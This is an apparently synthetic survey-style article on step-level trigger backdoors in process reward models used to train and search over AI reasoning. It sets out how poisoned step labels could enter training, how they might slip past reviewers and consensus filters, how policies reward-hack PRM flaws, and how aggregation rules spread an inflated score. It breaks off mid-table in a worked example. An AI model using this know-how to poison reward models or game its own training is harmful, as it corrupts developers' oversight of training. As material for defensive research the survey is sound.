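# Step-level trigger backdoors in process reward models for reasoning

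## What a process reward model does and what a planted trigger would change

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to each step of another model's reasoning. Large language models do better on hard problems, such as competition mathematics, when they write out intermediate steps before answering. Developers use the scores to train reasoning models and to choose among candidate solutions while a model is running. Because a PRM learns to score from examples, an attacker who can alter the examples might teach it to give a high score to any step that contains a certain phrase, whether or not the step makes sense. The harm would depend on how the scores are used.

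### From steps to scores

A step is one segment of a written solution, usually ending at a line break. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, write a solution as a question q followed by steps s₁, s₂ and so on, and they call the question together with the steps written so far a prefix. A PRM turns each prefix into a number:

rᵢ = PRM(q, s₁, …, sᵢ)

So the score of step 4 rates that step given the question and steps 1 to 3. It does not depend on step 5.

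The standard construction shows why. Jia and colleagues join the question and the steps into one text, with a blank line after each, and run that text once through a language model. At every blank line they take the model's internal state and feed it to a small classifier, which returns a probability. Language models of this type process text from left to right, so the state at a given blank line can carry information from anything earlier and from nothing later. A phrase in step 2 can therefore move the scores of steps 2, 3 and 4, but never the score of step 1. (Jia and colleagues have their classifier predict the probability of an error, so high is bad. Most PRMs use the opposite convention, a high score for a good step.)

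An outcome reward is a single number for the whole solution. It may come from a learned model or from an outcome check, which tests only the final answer, for example by comparing it with a known one. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, treat the learned outcome model as a trivial PRM that counts the whole solution as one step. Dividing the solution into more steps helps with credit assignment, which means deciding how much credit each part deserves for the result. If an error in step 7 of a ten-step solution makes the final answer wrong, an outcome check gives the whole solution zero, including the six correct steps, whereas a good PRM identifies step 7 as the error. However, human annotators or an automatic procedure must label the steps, and any of those labels could be wrong or tampered with.

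PRMs differ in what their scores measure. Some estimate the chance that a solution will eventually succeed. Their labels typically come from having a model finish the solution many times from a given prefix and counting how often it reaches the right answer. Others locate the first error, scoring a prefix by whether it is still free of mistakes. These two kinds of score can disagree. A true but useless step adds no error but doesn't improve the chance of success, and a slip that models usually notice and repair may barely lower that chance. Jia and colleagues object to success estimates on roughly these grounds, since a step's score then depends on what tends to come after it. Under first-error scoring, every prefix that extends a flawed one also counts as flawed, because it still contains the error. Among openly available models, *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026)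 describes Skywork-o1-Open-PRM as an estimator of success and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as a locator of first errors.

PRMs also differ in how they produce a score. A discriminative PRM outputs it directly, like the classifier above. A generative PRM first writes a judgement of each step in words, and its score can then be the probability it assigns to a word such as "correct". Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, built a generative PRM by fine-tuning existing reasoning models on 1,000 synthetic written verifications, which contain about 8,000 step labels. On a standard benchmark for finding errors, it beat discriminative PRMs trained on about a hundred times as many labels.

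A written judgement gives an auditor text to inspect, unlike a bare number, but nobody knows whether a planted trigger would leave a visible trace in that text. Judging in words also makes the result sensitive to how the instructions are worded. When Khalifa and colleagues used off-the-shelf reasoning models as judges, changing a few words of the instructions sometimes moved the judges' F1 score, a combined measure of missed errors and false alarms, by 3 to 4 points.

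### Training and search

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes solutions, a reward function scores them, and an update makes high-scoring text more likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, samples several solutions to each problem and computes an advantage for each by subtracting the group's mean reward from the solution's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. The update makes text with a positive advantage more probable and text with a negative advantage less probable. A PRM supplies some or all of the reward. If its scores contain a flaw that the policy runs into, repeated updates make the policy more likely to write text that the flaw rewards, and the policy keeps this behaviour after the developers switch the PRM off.

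In search, the policy stays fixed and the PRM helps decide which of its outputs to keep. Best-of-N selection samples N complete solutions and keeps the one with the highest score. Beam search extends several partial solutions by a step, scores them, drops the low-scoring ones and repeats. Khalifa and colleagues tested versions of both methods that include voting. In most of their best-of-N runs, they added up the scores of all solutions that shared a final answer and chose the answer with the highest total. In beam search, they chose the most common answer among the remaining solutions. These selection rules affect how much a single inflated score can change the result. With either method, a flawed PRM affects each query separately, and replacing it stops the damage.

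### How far developers use PRMs in late 2026

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on DeepSeek's reasoning model, lists PRMs under "Unsuccessful Attempts" and gives three reasons. First, general reasoning does not divide cleanly into steps. Second, it is hard to decide whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling does not scale. Third, a model-based PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", meaning that the policy gains reward by exploiting flaws in the reward without doing the task better. *DeepSeek-R1* still describes PRMs as good at reranking finished responses and assisting guided search, but concludes that their gains in large-scale reinforcement learning did not justify the extra computation.

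A year and a half later, Sullivan and Koller still described the adoption of learned PRMs in reinforcement learning as limited, and knew of only four works that combined GRPO with step-level rewards. Their theorem gives another reason to do without a learned PRM. It shows that when several sampled solutions open with the same text, GRPO with plain outcome rewards is mathematically equivalent to a scheme that scores the shared opening by the average result of the solutions that continue it. This scoring uses no separate network that an attacker could poison.

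Step scores have nevertheless returned, mostly for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by clicking, searching or calling tools. A single score at the end of a long task gives the training algorithm little information about any one action. *RLAnything* (2026) uses a vision-language model as the PRM for an agent that operates a graphical interface. For each step, the PRM receives a summary of earlier actions, recent screenshots and the agent's latest response, including its reasoning, and returns 1 or −1. *SeekJudge* (2026), also aimed at computer-use agents, uses a model to sort every step into one of nine classes, each with a fixed score that contributes to the training reward.

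Other systems use the phrase "process reward" for something different. The account of *Forge*, the framework behind MiniMax's M2.5 model, describes process rewards that penalise faults such as mixing languages or making particular errors in tool calls, but it does not specify whether a learned model or ordinary code detects them. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (Xu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules instead of a learned PRM. These rules match citations to source passages, rerun the agent's own tests on its code and recompute the numeric equalities in a solution, a check that a trigger phrase cannot influence.

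Estimates of how far the practice has spread need care for the same reason. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) name seven recent systems, including Nemotron-Cascade 2, that they say rely on evaluators that assign credit to intermediate steps. But they count PRMs as only one class of such evaluators, so a poisoned PRM may not be able to reach all seven. Plenty of current work also scores whole responses. *QUEST* (2026) trains a research agent with one reward per attempt, and the reward system in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) consists of task-specific verifiers, a model that compares complete responses, and judges for search results and reports. *VeriGate* (2026) supervises steps, but behind a verifier, and calls naive reliance on PRMs as the primary reward "problematic".

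Anyone assessing a pipeline can check whether it uses a learned model to score text that the policy wrote, regardless of the model's label. *RLAnything* does, as does any search that ranks solutions with a downloaded PRM, but the rules of Xu and colleagues do not.

### Where the trigger sits

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, the trigger. In a poisoned PRM, the trigger would be a phrase that raises the score regardless of the surrounding text. The model would score text without the phrase normally, which makes the backdoor hard to notice. *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (2023) describes this pattern for a reward model that compares two complete responses. The poisoned model picks the right response in clean pairs but switches its preference when the other response contains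 the trigger, a particular word or sentence.

Most of the better-known work puts the trigger in the user's prompt. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), the attacker appends a secret word such as "SUDO" to some prompts and labels the more harmful of two responses as the better one. The attacker wants the reward model to prefer the harmful response when the secret word is present and the harmless one otherwise. Reinforcement learning should then train the policy to behave well unless a user types the word. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) plants a similar prompt trigger through the training problems alone, without a reward model. In *BadChain* (2024), a phrase in the prompt leads the model to write a false reasoning step that multiplies the answer by 2.1, so the step is the result of the attack rather than its trigger.

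The policy doesn't control whether a trigger phrase appears in the prompt, so it can only learn how to respond to one. It can, however, learn to write a trigger phrase in its own reasoning steps, and a poisoned PRM would reward that phrase on every problem. Training would therefore likely produce a policy that habitually writes the phrase on ordinary questions, with no secret user needed to set it off. This prediction follows from how reinforcement learning works, but no one has observed it with a planted step trigger.

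### Planted triggers and accidental weaknesses

Untampered PRMs also give high scores to bad reasoning. Shihab and colleagues padded solutions with redundant restatements that left the answer unchanged, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM raised its score by more than a tenth on 47.6% of them. Tiwari and colleagues used the PRM's gradients to search for strings of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) that raise the scores of flawed solutions. On the smaller Skywork model (1.5 billion parameters), a 100-token string raised the average score from 0.305 to 0.924 on problems not used in the search. Such strings typically consisted of connectives like "Therefore" and "Thus" and formatting tokens.

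They then used reinforcement learning for the search. They trained a small policy with GRPO on problems from AIME, a hard American school competition, with PRM scores as the only reward. Under the smaller Skywork model, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy peaked at 3 to 4%. Under the Qwen model, the policy collapsed into writing only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step.", which received a perfect score but solved nothing. The policy had only 1.5 billion parameters and could solve almost none of these problems before training, so it had little chance of earning reward by solving them. A stronger policy might have drifted less.

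Other training runs have failed in similar ways. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports policies that learned to output empty or nonsensical responses, or a single step, because the PRM rewarded these outputs. Other parts of the training setup can also contribute. *Stop Summation* (2025) traces one collapse into single-step answers to the baseline used to compute the advantage, which penalised solutions with more steps.

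The sentence that the Qwen model rewarded looks a lot like a trigger, but it scored well because it contains no mathematics, and so no error for a PRM that detects first errors to penalize. If a wrong equation followed it, the score should fall. A planted trigger would keep the score high despite the wrong equation. It could also be an arbitrary phrase, rare enough that no benchmark contains it, whereas the accidental weaknesses found so far mostly involve features of ordinary solutions, such as connectives, padding or brevity. The same rarity could make the trigger ineffective, since a policy that never happens to write the phrase is never rewarded for it.

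The training algorithm treats an inflated score the same way whatever caused it. Experiments on accidental weaknesses are therefore decent evidence about what reinforcement learning does with an inflated score that the policy can reach, but they provide no evidence about how easily an attacker could plant a trigger or how cleanly it would work.

### One step or every step after it

A planted trigger could affect the scores in two ways. A one-step effect raises only the score of the step that contains the trigger. A carry-over effect also raises the scores of later steps, because the trigger phrase stays in their prefix. The invented scores below are for a four-step solution whose first error is in step 3, where the trigger also appears.

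| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| One-step effect | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Carry-over effect | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In the second row, the score for step 4 still indicates that the solution is wrong. In the third row, none of the scores indicate the error, so a pipeline that judges a solution by its lowest score would rate this one 0.8 instead of 0.2.

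The left-to-right construction permits either effect, and which one a poisoned PRM showed would depend on its training data. The pipeline can also limit how much earlier text reaches the PRM. In *RLAnything*, the PRM receives the agent's latest reasoning in full but only a summary of its earlier actions, so a trigger phrase in the reasoning of step 3 would probably be missing from the PRM's input by step 5, unless the summary included it.

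The token experiments of Tiwari and colleagues bear on this indirectly. For the Skywork models, they used the last score and appended the tokens at the end of the solution, where the PRM produces that score. For the Qwen model, they used the lowest score and had to place the tokens before the solution, because tokens after the wrong step could not have affected that score. The string therefore had to raise the scores of later steps, but on problems not used in the search for the string, the average fell from 0.287 to 0.245. This is weak evidence that carry-over is harder to achieve, because the average for the larger Skywork model, with 7 billion parameters, rose only from 0.320 to 0.377 even with the tokens at the end, and each test used only eight solutions. The strings also came from a search against a finished model, whereas an attacker who poisons the training data would shape the model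 itself.

### What experiments have covered

No published experiment appears to have planted a step-level trigger in a PRM, or measured how one affects a policy trained with the PRM or a search guided by it. Searches of research preprints in early December 2026 found none, though a company may have run such a test privately. Researchers have measured accidental weaknesses in PRMs and how those weaknesses affect reinforcement learning. They have also planted triggers, in the prompt or in the response, in reward models that judge whole responses.

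Arithmetic can close part of the gap between those results and a poisoned PRM. Given the step scores and the rule that combines them, anyone can calculate how one inflated score changes the total. How readily a PRM would learn such a phrase and how soon a policy would happen to produce it are empirical questions, and no one has measured either yet.

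## How poisoned step labels could enter a process reward model

A PRM can learn a trigger phrase if its training data contains enough flawed steps that include the phrase and are labeled "correct". In most pipelines, the steps and their labels come from different people or programs. An attacker who controls both is much stronger than one who controls only the text or only the labels, so the risk from each source of labels depends on who writes the solutions as well as who judges them.

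### Human labels

The best-known human-labelled dataset is PRM800K, which OpenAI released in 2023. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes it in detail. A language model wrote solutions to competition mathematics problems, and hired labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral. The labellers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution. The training set has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

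The labellers were in the best position to add false labels, but for most of the project they could not choose the text. In the first phase, which produced about 5% of the labels, a labeller could write a new step when every step the model offered was bad. After that, labellers judged only finished solutions that the model had written. A dishonest labeller would then have had to wait for the trigger phrase to appear in the model's solutions, so only a fairly common phrase would have worked. Someone who edits the dataset afterwards or republishes an altered copy can change both the text and the labels.

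Before the second phase, OpenAI gave each labeller 30 test questions and admitted only those who agreed with the reference labels at least 75% of the time. In each of the ten rounds that followed, it mixed in 10 to 20 more test problems and removed labellers whose performance had dropped too far. These checks catch careless labellers, but they would miss one who labelled honestly except where a certain phrase appeared, unless a test problem happened to contain that phrase.

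A reviewer who opened the file would see an ordinary solution. A pointless phrase is not a fault in itself. *VersaPRM* (2025), which presents a PRM for several subjects, uses labelling rules that accept a correct step containing basic encouragement such as "Good job!" To spot the false label, the reviewer would have to check the mathematics and find the error beside the phrase. A reviewer can also flag for a second look any solution that has a wrong final answer but no negative labels, since it must contain an error somewhere. This simple check catches a labeller who approves every step, but misses one who approves the flawed step and then marks a later step as the first error.

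The two kinds of false labelling would also teach the PRM different things. *AutoPRM* (2024) describes a scheme in which the annotator names only the first significant error. Every earlier step counts as correct, and that step and all later ones count as incorrect. Suppose step 4 of a ten-step solution contains both the first error and the phrase. An annotator who places the error in step 5 changes only step 4's label, so the PRM is trained on a high label for the step with the phrase and low labels after it, which is the pattern of a one-step effect. An annotator who reports no error changes seven labels, so steps 5 to 10 also have high labels with the phrase in their prefix, which is the pattern of a carry-over effect. PRM800K lies between these cases because labelling in its second phase stopped at the first negative step, so later steps have no labels.

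The way Lightman and colleagues chose solutions to label might also have weakened a trigger by accident. They retrained their PRM between rounds and showed labellers the wrong-answer solutions that the current PRM scored highest. If the PRM had learned a trigger in an early round, flawed solutions containing the trigger phrase would have scored higher and been more likely to reach honest labellers, who could mark their errors. Dishonest labellers would also have had more chances to reinforce the trigger. If most labellers were honest, the trigger seems more likely to have been weakened than reinforced, but this is a guess.

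### Labels from sampled completions

Human labelling is expensive, so many developers have a model, the completer, finish the solution several times from each step and compute the step's label from the results. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) compared two labelling rules. Under the hard rule, a step is labelled correct if at least one completion reaches the known answer, while under the soft rule its label is the fraction of completions that do. Using eight completions per step, they labelled about 170,000 solutions to grade-school problems and 270,000 to competition problems.

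No person decides these labels, so an attacker would have to tamper with the computation or its output. A false reference answer could make the labels for that problem wrong, but it would not link them to a trigger phrase. Inserting the phrase into solutions would achieve little by itself, because the labels depend on whether the completions succeed, and a phrase irrelevant to the problem will rarely affect that. A compromised completer could produce false labels, and anyone able to edit the finished file could insert them.

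A reviewer can repeat the sampling for any suspicious step, but labels made this way are often wrong even without poisoning. If the completer recovers from a flawed step 10% of the time, the hard rule with eight completions calls that step correct with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%, while the soft rule gives it about 0.1 on average. Wang and colleagues labelled 160 steps by hand and found that hard labels from four completions were right for 86% of them. More completions made the hard labels less accurate, which they attributed to false positives.

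*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested stricter rules by sampling eight completions per step and varying the threshold from one-eighth to seven-eighths. The PRMs got worse as the threshold rose, so the team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, recommends the lenient rule. Labels in newer work are still noisy. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) trains a PRM on sampled labels to help write software tests, and people who checked 450 step labels by hand corrected 46 (10.2%).

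Such error rates make poisoned labels harder to notice. In a review of 450 labels, poisoning at 1% would add four or five false labels to the 46 or so that are wrong anyway. At 0.1%, a random sample of that size would contain no poisoned labels about 64% of the time. However, poisoned labels would all err in the same direction, and the steps they are attached to would share a phrase. A reviewer who compares the wording of wrongly approved steps therefore has a better chance of noticing them than one who only counts mistakes.

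### Labels written by a language model

A language model can also read a solution and judge each step directly. *PRO-Step* (2026) uses the open model QwQ-32B to label steps this way, then trains a PRM on the labels for models that search documents before they answer. The research team's hand labels for 50 attempts matched QwQ-32B's on 84% of the steps. In a further audit with a frontier model, agreement measured by κ (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.82 on answer steps, 0.52 on search steps and only 0.12 on reasoning steps. *PRO-Step* attributes the last figure to how subjective it is to decide whether reasoning adds anything useful, and reasoning steps made up just a tenth of the audit. Still, a step-level trigger would often appear in reasoning text, where even honest judges barely agree and a false label would be hardest to recognise.

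Unlike sampling, labelling with a language-model judge exposes the labeller to the trigger phrase. If the phrase sways the judge, the judge will write the false labels, and the attacker only has to get text into the solutions. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies of language models as evaluators. It lists labelling data, filtering noisy inputs and verifying annotations among the uses of such judges. One attack it describes is an injected instruction that makes a judge select the attacker's response. A reviewer who compared the poisoned dataset with the judge's output would find that the labels match, because nobody altered them. Repeating the labelling with the same judge would reproduce the error, so the labels need a different kind of check.

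The labeller can also be another PRM. Lightman and colleagues used their largest PRM to label solutions for smaller ones because human labels were too costly for the number of experiments they wanted. If the large model had a trigger phrase, it would pass false labels on to the smaller ones wherever that phrase occurred in the solutions.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that a newer approach replaces the judge with formal verification tools. A step's wording should have little effect on a formal check, but the method only works for steps that can be expressed in a formal language.

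### Keeping only labels that two methods agree on

Zhang and colleagues labelled each solution using both sampling and a model judge, and kept it only if both methods placed the first error at the same step. This consensus filter cut one dataset of 860,000 solutions to about 40% of its size and another from 3 million to 1.5 million.

Their reason was accuracy, not security. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution or recognize that there is none, a PRM trained on 860,000 solutions with sampled labels reached an average F1 score of 40.1. With a judge's labels on the same solutions, the score was 46.5. With human labels from PRM800K, it was 56.5, using less than a third as many solutions. Training on the 40% of solutions that passed the filter worked about as well as training on all the judge's labels.

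The filter should also remove many poisoned labels. If a phrase causes the judge to approve a flawed step, the sampled label, which hardly depends on wording, will often disagree, and the filter will discard the whole solution. If someone has falsified a sampled label, the judge's label may still disagree with it. Neither case requires anyone to know the phrase or suspect an attack.

The share of false labels that pass the filter depends on how often the uncompromised method makes the same mistake. The judge in the Qwen filter, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, found the first error in 62.8% of flawed solutions to ProcessBench's grade-school problems but in only 36.6% on its hardest set, Omni-MATH. If the labels from sampling were false, up to 63% of them might therefore survive on problems as hard as Omni-MATH's. The real share should be lower, because the judge would have to agree with the false label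 and not merely miss the error. If the judge were swayed instead, sampling would agree with it wherever a completer can easily repair the flawed step, because the lenient rule marks those steps correct anyway.

False labels that survive filtering make up a larger share of the remaining data. If 1% of the solutions were poisoned and all of those passed a filter that kept 40% of the data, they would be 2.5% of what remained. The filter also can't catch changes someone makes to the file after filtering.

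### Downloaded weights

Many teams download a finished PRM and never see its training labels. Zhang and colleagues, for example, published PRMs with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. A publisher could plant a trigger in such a model before releasing it. An intruder in the publisher's account could also plant one, as could someone who uploads a retrained or compressed copy under a similar name.

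The person who downloads the model receives billions of numbers but no labels, so none of the label filters apply. A checksum, a short fingerprint of a file, can confirm that the copy matches the one the publisher posted, but it can't show how the publisher trained the model. Benchmark results also reveal little, since a backdoored PRM should score text normally when the trigger phrase is absent. The trigger might also predate the PRM. Zhang and colleagues started from general Qwen mathematics models and replaced the part that predicts the next word with a small network that outputs a score. A PRM built this way could inherit a weakness from the original model.

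Publishing the training data alongside the weights helps only if someone retrains the model on it, because the publisher may have used different data.

### One solution, many labels

Poisoning experiments usually report the share of examples that the attacker altered. For a PRM, that number is ambiguous because an example could be a step label or a whole solution. PRM800K has nearly eleven labels per solution, and 1% of its labels is 8,000. An attacker could falsify that many labels by altering one in each of 8,000 solutions, which is more than a tenth of the total, or by altering every label in about 750 solutions. A reviewer who samples solutions is much more likely to find a poisoned one in the first case, but it would contain only one false label among about ten unaltered ones.

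Wang and colleagues' training objective also adds up one error term per step, so in a solution of about ten steps, a single false label contributes about a tenth of the training signal. The unpoisoned labels around it could dilute its influence. They could also strengthen the PRM's association between the trigger phrase and the high label, because they provide evidence that the writer's style and the topic do not explain that label. No experiment has separated these effects.

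Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) report in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K are correct but only 14.2% of the solutions are, because a wrong solution usually contains several sound steps before its first error. They treat the remaining 27% of steps as incorrect, but negative labels must be rarer than that. In the second phase of labelling, each solution could receive at most one negative label out of about eleven, or roughly 9%. Neutral labels probably make up much of the difference.

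A run of "correct" labels on one phrase is therefore weak evidence of tampering. If labels were independent of wording, a phrase that occurs in five steps would have only "correct" labels about 21% of the time, and one that occurs in ten steps about 4% of the time. A large dataset contains thousands of uncommon phrases, and many of them would show this pattern without tampering. But errors are scarce enough that even modest poisoning matters. The 8,000 false labels in the example above equal more than a tenth of the number of negative labels from which the PRM learns to recognize errors.

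Agrawal and colleagues argue that this imbalance, together with the standard training objective, leads PRMs to give wrong steps too much credit. On PRMBench, another test of step scoring, a Qwen PRM recognised 95.4% of correct steps but only 30.7% of incorrect ones. The pattern is common but not universal, since GenPRM-7B recognised 52.3% of correct steps and 73.9% of incorrect ones. In related work, Tiwari and colleagues attribute 43% of the reward gains in their training experiments to style rather than better reasoning. To measure the effect of a planted trigger, an experimenter would have to subtract this existing leniency. If a PRM already approves 69% of wrong steps, a trigger can raise that rate by at most 31 percentage points, though it could also raise the scores of steps that were already approved.

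The remedy that Agrawal and colleagues propose might change how a PRM learns a trigger. They train the PRM to score a correct step above an incorrect one that follows the same prefix. They increase the number of these pairs from about 26,000 to 220,000 by taking later steps from a solution and using them as wrong continuations of an earlier point. A step that contains the trigger phrase and is wrongly labeled correct could then be the better step in several pairs. It could also be the worse step in others, where it comes too early, and those pairs would teach the PRM that the phrase does not guarantee a high score. It is unknown which effect would be stronger.

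### Poisoning experiments on other reward models

Shen, Chen and colleagues, in *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, came closest to testing a step trigger in one respect, because they put the trigger in the text being scored. They trained reward models to choose the better of two responses on four datasets, covering question answering, translation, summarisation and paraphrase. In 1% of the training examples, they added a trigger, either a word or a sentence, to a response and labelled that response as preferred. When they added the trigger to the worse response at test time, the larger model, with 7 billion parameters, chose that response 85.5% of the time with the word and 88.4% with the sentence. Training with the word trigger reduced its average accuracy on clean pairs only from 75.3% to 74.6%.

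Those success rates overstate what the poisoning did. An unpoisoned model with 75.3% accuracy already chooses the worse response about a quarter of the time. Both triggers were phrases of praise, which a clean reward model might score highly anyway, and Shen and colleagues give no success rate for a clean model on the same altered text. Even so, the success rates are too high for ordinary errors to explain. Shen and colleagues did not train a policy with the poisoned models, and they doubted the attack was feasible in practice because most institutions guard their training data.

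In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr traced the effects of poisoned data from the reward model to the policy, using a trigger in the user's prompt. They found that poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 conversations, was enough to corrupt the reward model. With the trigger present, the share of pairs in which a 7-billion-parameter model scored the safer response higher fell from 73.3% to 42.5%. At 5% poisoning it fell to 28.2%, while accuracy on clean prompts stayed around 74%. Six other triggers, some as short as a single token, worked about as well. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) also places its trigger in the prompt, and studies backdoored reward models through their internal features.

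Corrupting the trained policy took about ten times as much poison. With one pass of reinforcement learning, policies of 7 and 13 billion parameters gave harmful answers to prompts with the trigger only once the poisoning rate reached 5%. With two passes, a rate of 3% was enough, though the effect was weaker. A rate of 3% was also enough when the attacker targeted a single harmful topic. Rando and Tramèr suggest that reinforcement learning may tolerate poison because it already has to tolerate disagreement among honest annotators.

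The 5% threshold does not transfer to a step-level trigger, and the threshold for a PRM could be higher or lower. The setup behind the 5% figure reuses the reward model's training prompts during reinforcement learning, so a higher poisoning rate both strengthens the reward model's backdoor and gives the policy more prompts that contain the trigger. With a step-level trigger, the policy has to write the trigger itself because no prompt contains it.

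In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied judge models that write feedback on a response and then rate it from 1 to 5. Such a judge is closer to a generative PRM than one that chooses between two responses, because it gives each response its own score. They poisoned the judge's training data and separately trained the model being evaluated to put the trigger in every answer. When they poisoned 1% of the judge's data, the average score of the evaluated model's answers to 80 test prompts rose from 1.4 to 4.6, and 81.2% of the answers received the top score.

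That result assumes an attacker with full access, who controls the text and labels and chooses which examples to poison. Tong and colleagues compare this attacker with weaker ones at a poisoning rate of 10%. The table shows their results when the trigger is a rare word.

| Attacker | Controls | Score from clean judge | Score from poisoned judge | Answers with top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web author | Text | 1.31 | 2.33 | 1.3% |
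| Annotator | Text and labels | 1.35 | 2.96 | 25.0% |
| Full access | Text, labels and choice of examples | 1.51 | 4.90 | 93.8% |

The ranking is less clear for other triggers. When the trigger was a writing style instead of a word, the annotator got the top score for 85% of answers, but the judge's agreement with GPT-4o-mini on clean answers dropped from 42.5% to 23.8%, which might have alerted someone. Small differences between settings mean little because there were only 80 prompts and agreement was low to begin with.

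Tong and colleagues also found a defence that doesn't require knowing the trigger. They averaged the weights of two poisoned judges fine-tuned from the same base model, one for scores and one for pairwise choices. The share of top scores under full access fell from 93.8% to zero, and agreement on clean answers did not fall. Further training on clean data reduced the share to 6.3%. Someone who downloads a PRM could try averaging if a second PRM with the same base is available, but Tong and colleagues tested only judges that evaluate whole responses.

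### How far these results apply to PRMs

A PRM can probably learn a trigger from a small share of its data without losing much accuracy elsewhere, because PRMs resemble other models that have been backdoored. Rando and Tramèr added a scoring layer to a language model, much as Zhang and colleagues did for their PRMs, and the judges in *BadJudge* write feedback before they score, as generative PRMs do. Current PRMs overlook so many errors that judgments of mathematics are probably not much harder to corrupt than judgments of taste, even though a mathematical error leaves evidence in the text.

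Each model in these experiments scored a whole response rather than individual steps, so the results don't show how far a trigger's influence would spread within a solution. It is still unknown whether poisoned step labels would inflate only the triggered step's score or also the scores of later steps, and how much poisoned data each effect would need.

None of the three studies passed the poisoned data through a filter like Qwen's either, and Rando and Tramèr explicitly assume that nobody checks for adversarial labels. The poisoning rates, 0.5% in their study and 1% in the other two, are shares of the data that reached training. If a pipeline filtered data by comparing two kinds of label, an attacker at the source would have to falsify more than that, because the filter would discard some of the poisoned data. The filter would not affect an attacker who can edit the data after filtering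 or who supplies the finished weights.

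## How one inflated step changes the score of a whole solution

A PRM, poisoned or not, scores each step separately, but a pipeline that ranks or rewards whole solutions needs one score per solution. An aggregation rule, usually a line or two of code outside the PRM, combines the step scores into that number. Depending on the rule, one inflated step can determine the solution's score or leave it unchanged.

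### The rules and who uses them

Suppose a solution's n steps have scores r₁ to rₙ, and a trigger raises the score of step i from rᵢ to r′ without changing the others.

| Rule | Score of the solution | Effect of the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Last score | rₙ | None, unless step i is the last step; the total is then r′ |
| Minimum | The lowest of r₁, …, rₙ | None, unless step i had the lowest score; the total then rises to r′ or to the next-lowest score, whichever is lower |
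| Product | r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ | Multiplies the total by r′/rᵢ |
| Mean | (r₁ + … + rₙ)/n | Adds (r′ − rᵢ)/n |
| Sum | r₁ + … + rₙ | Adds r′ − rᵢ |

Lightman and colleagues define a solution's score as the probability that every step is correct, and compute it as the product of the step scores. *Math-Shepherd* uses the minimum step score instead, as do the main experiments in *SCAN* (2025). *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found the mean slightly more accurate than the minimum but kept the minimum, on the grounds that a single error invalidates a whole proof.

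The last score suits PRMs that estimate the chance of success. Zhang and colleagues argue that a pipeline should not multiply these estimates, because they depend on one another, and that the estimate at the final step already reflects the whole solution. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, trained a PRM of this type and got better results with the last score than with any other rule they tried. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* and *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also rank solutions by their last score.

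Skywork averages the step scores in the evaluations on its model card. *TrajSelector* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also averages them, using a small scorer that takes the reasoning model's internal states as input instead of its text. *Grounding the Score* (2026) uses the geometric mean, the nth root of the product, for PRMs that handle images and text. Taking the root removes the product's bias against long solutions, which Lightman and colleagues noticed in their own results. Jia and colleagues use the product for PRMs that output probabilities and the minimum for PRMs whose scores can be any real number. Sums occur mainly in reinforcement learning, where *Stop Summation* argues against them because the total's possible range grows with the number of steps.

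The rule for combining step scores doesn't come with the PRM's weights, and research teams have used different rules for the same models. Zhang and colleagues, who built the Qwen PRMs, multiply the step scores of every PRM they compare. Shihab and colleagues average the scores for all five PRMs they use, including a Qwen model. Tiwari and colleagues take the lowest score for the Qwen model and the last score for the Skywork models, although Skywork itself uses the mean. Someone assessing a pipeline therefore has to read the code that combines the scores.

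The choice of rule for combining step scores often makes little difference on ordinary solutions. When Lightman and colleagues picked the best of 1,860 solutions to each problem, the product gave 78.2% accuracy and the minimum 77.6%. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* compared the last score with the product on solutions from four language models, and the average accuracies differed by at most one percentage point. In the main exception, Zhang and colleagues found that PRMs trained on sampled labels did significantly better with the last score, while those trained on labels from humans or a model judge did better with the product or the minimum. A developer whose PRM was trained on human or model-judge labels could probably choose a rule for its resistance to triggers and lose little accuracy.

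### A worked example

Suppose a five-step solution has an error in step 3. The PRM scores its steps 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, and a trigger raises the score of an affected step to 0.99. The bottom row shows a sound solution that scores 0.9 on every step.

| | Minimum | Product | Mean | Last score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 0.2 | 0.019 | 0.54 | 0.3 |
| One-step effect in step 2 | 0.2 | 0.021 | 0.558 | 0.3 |
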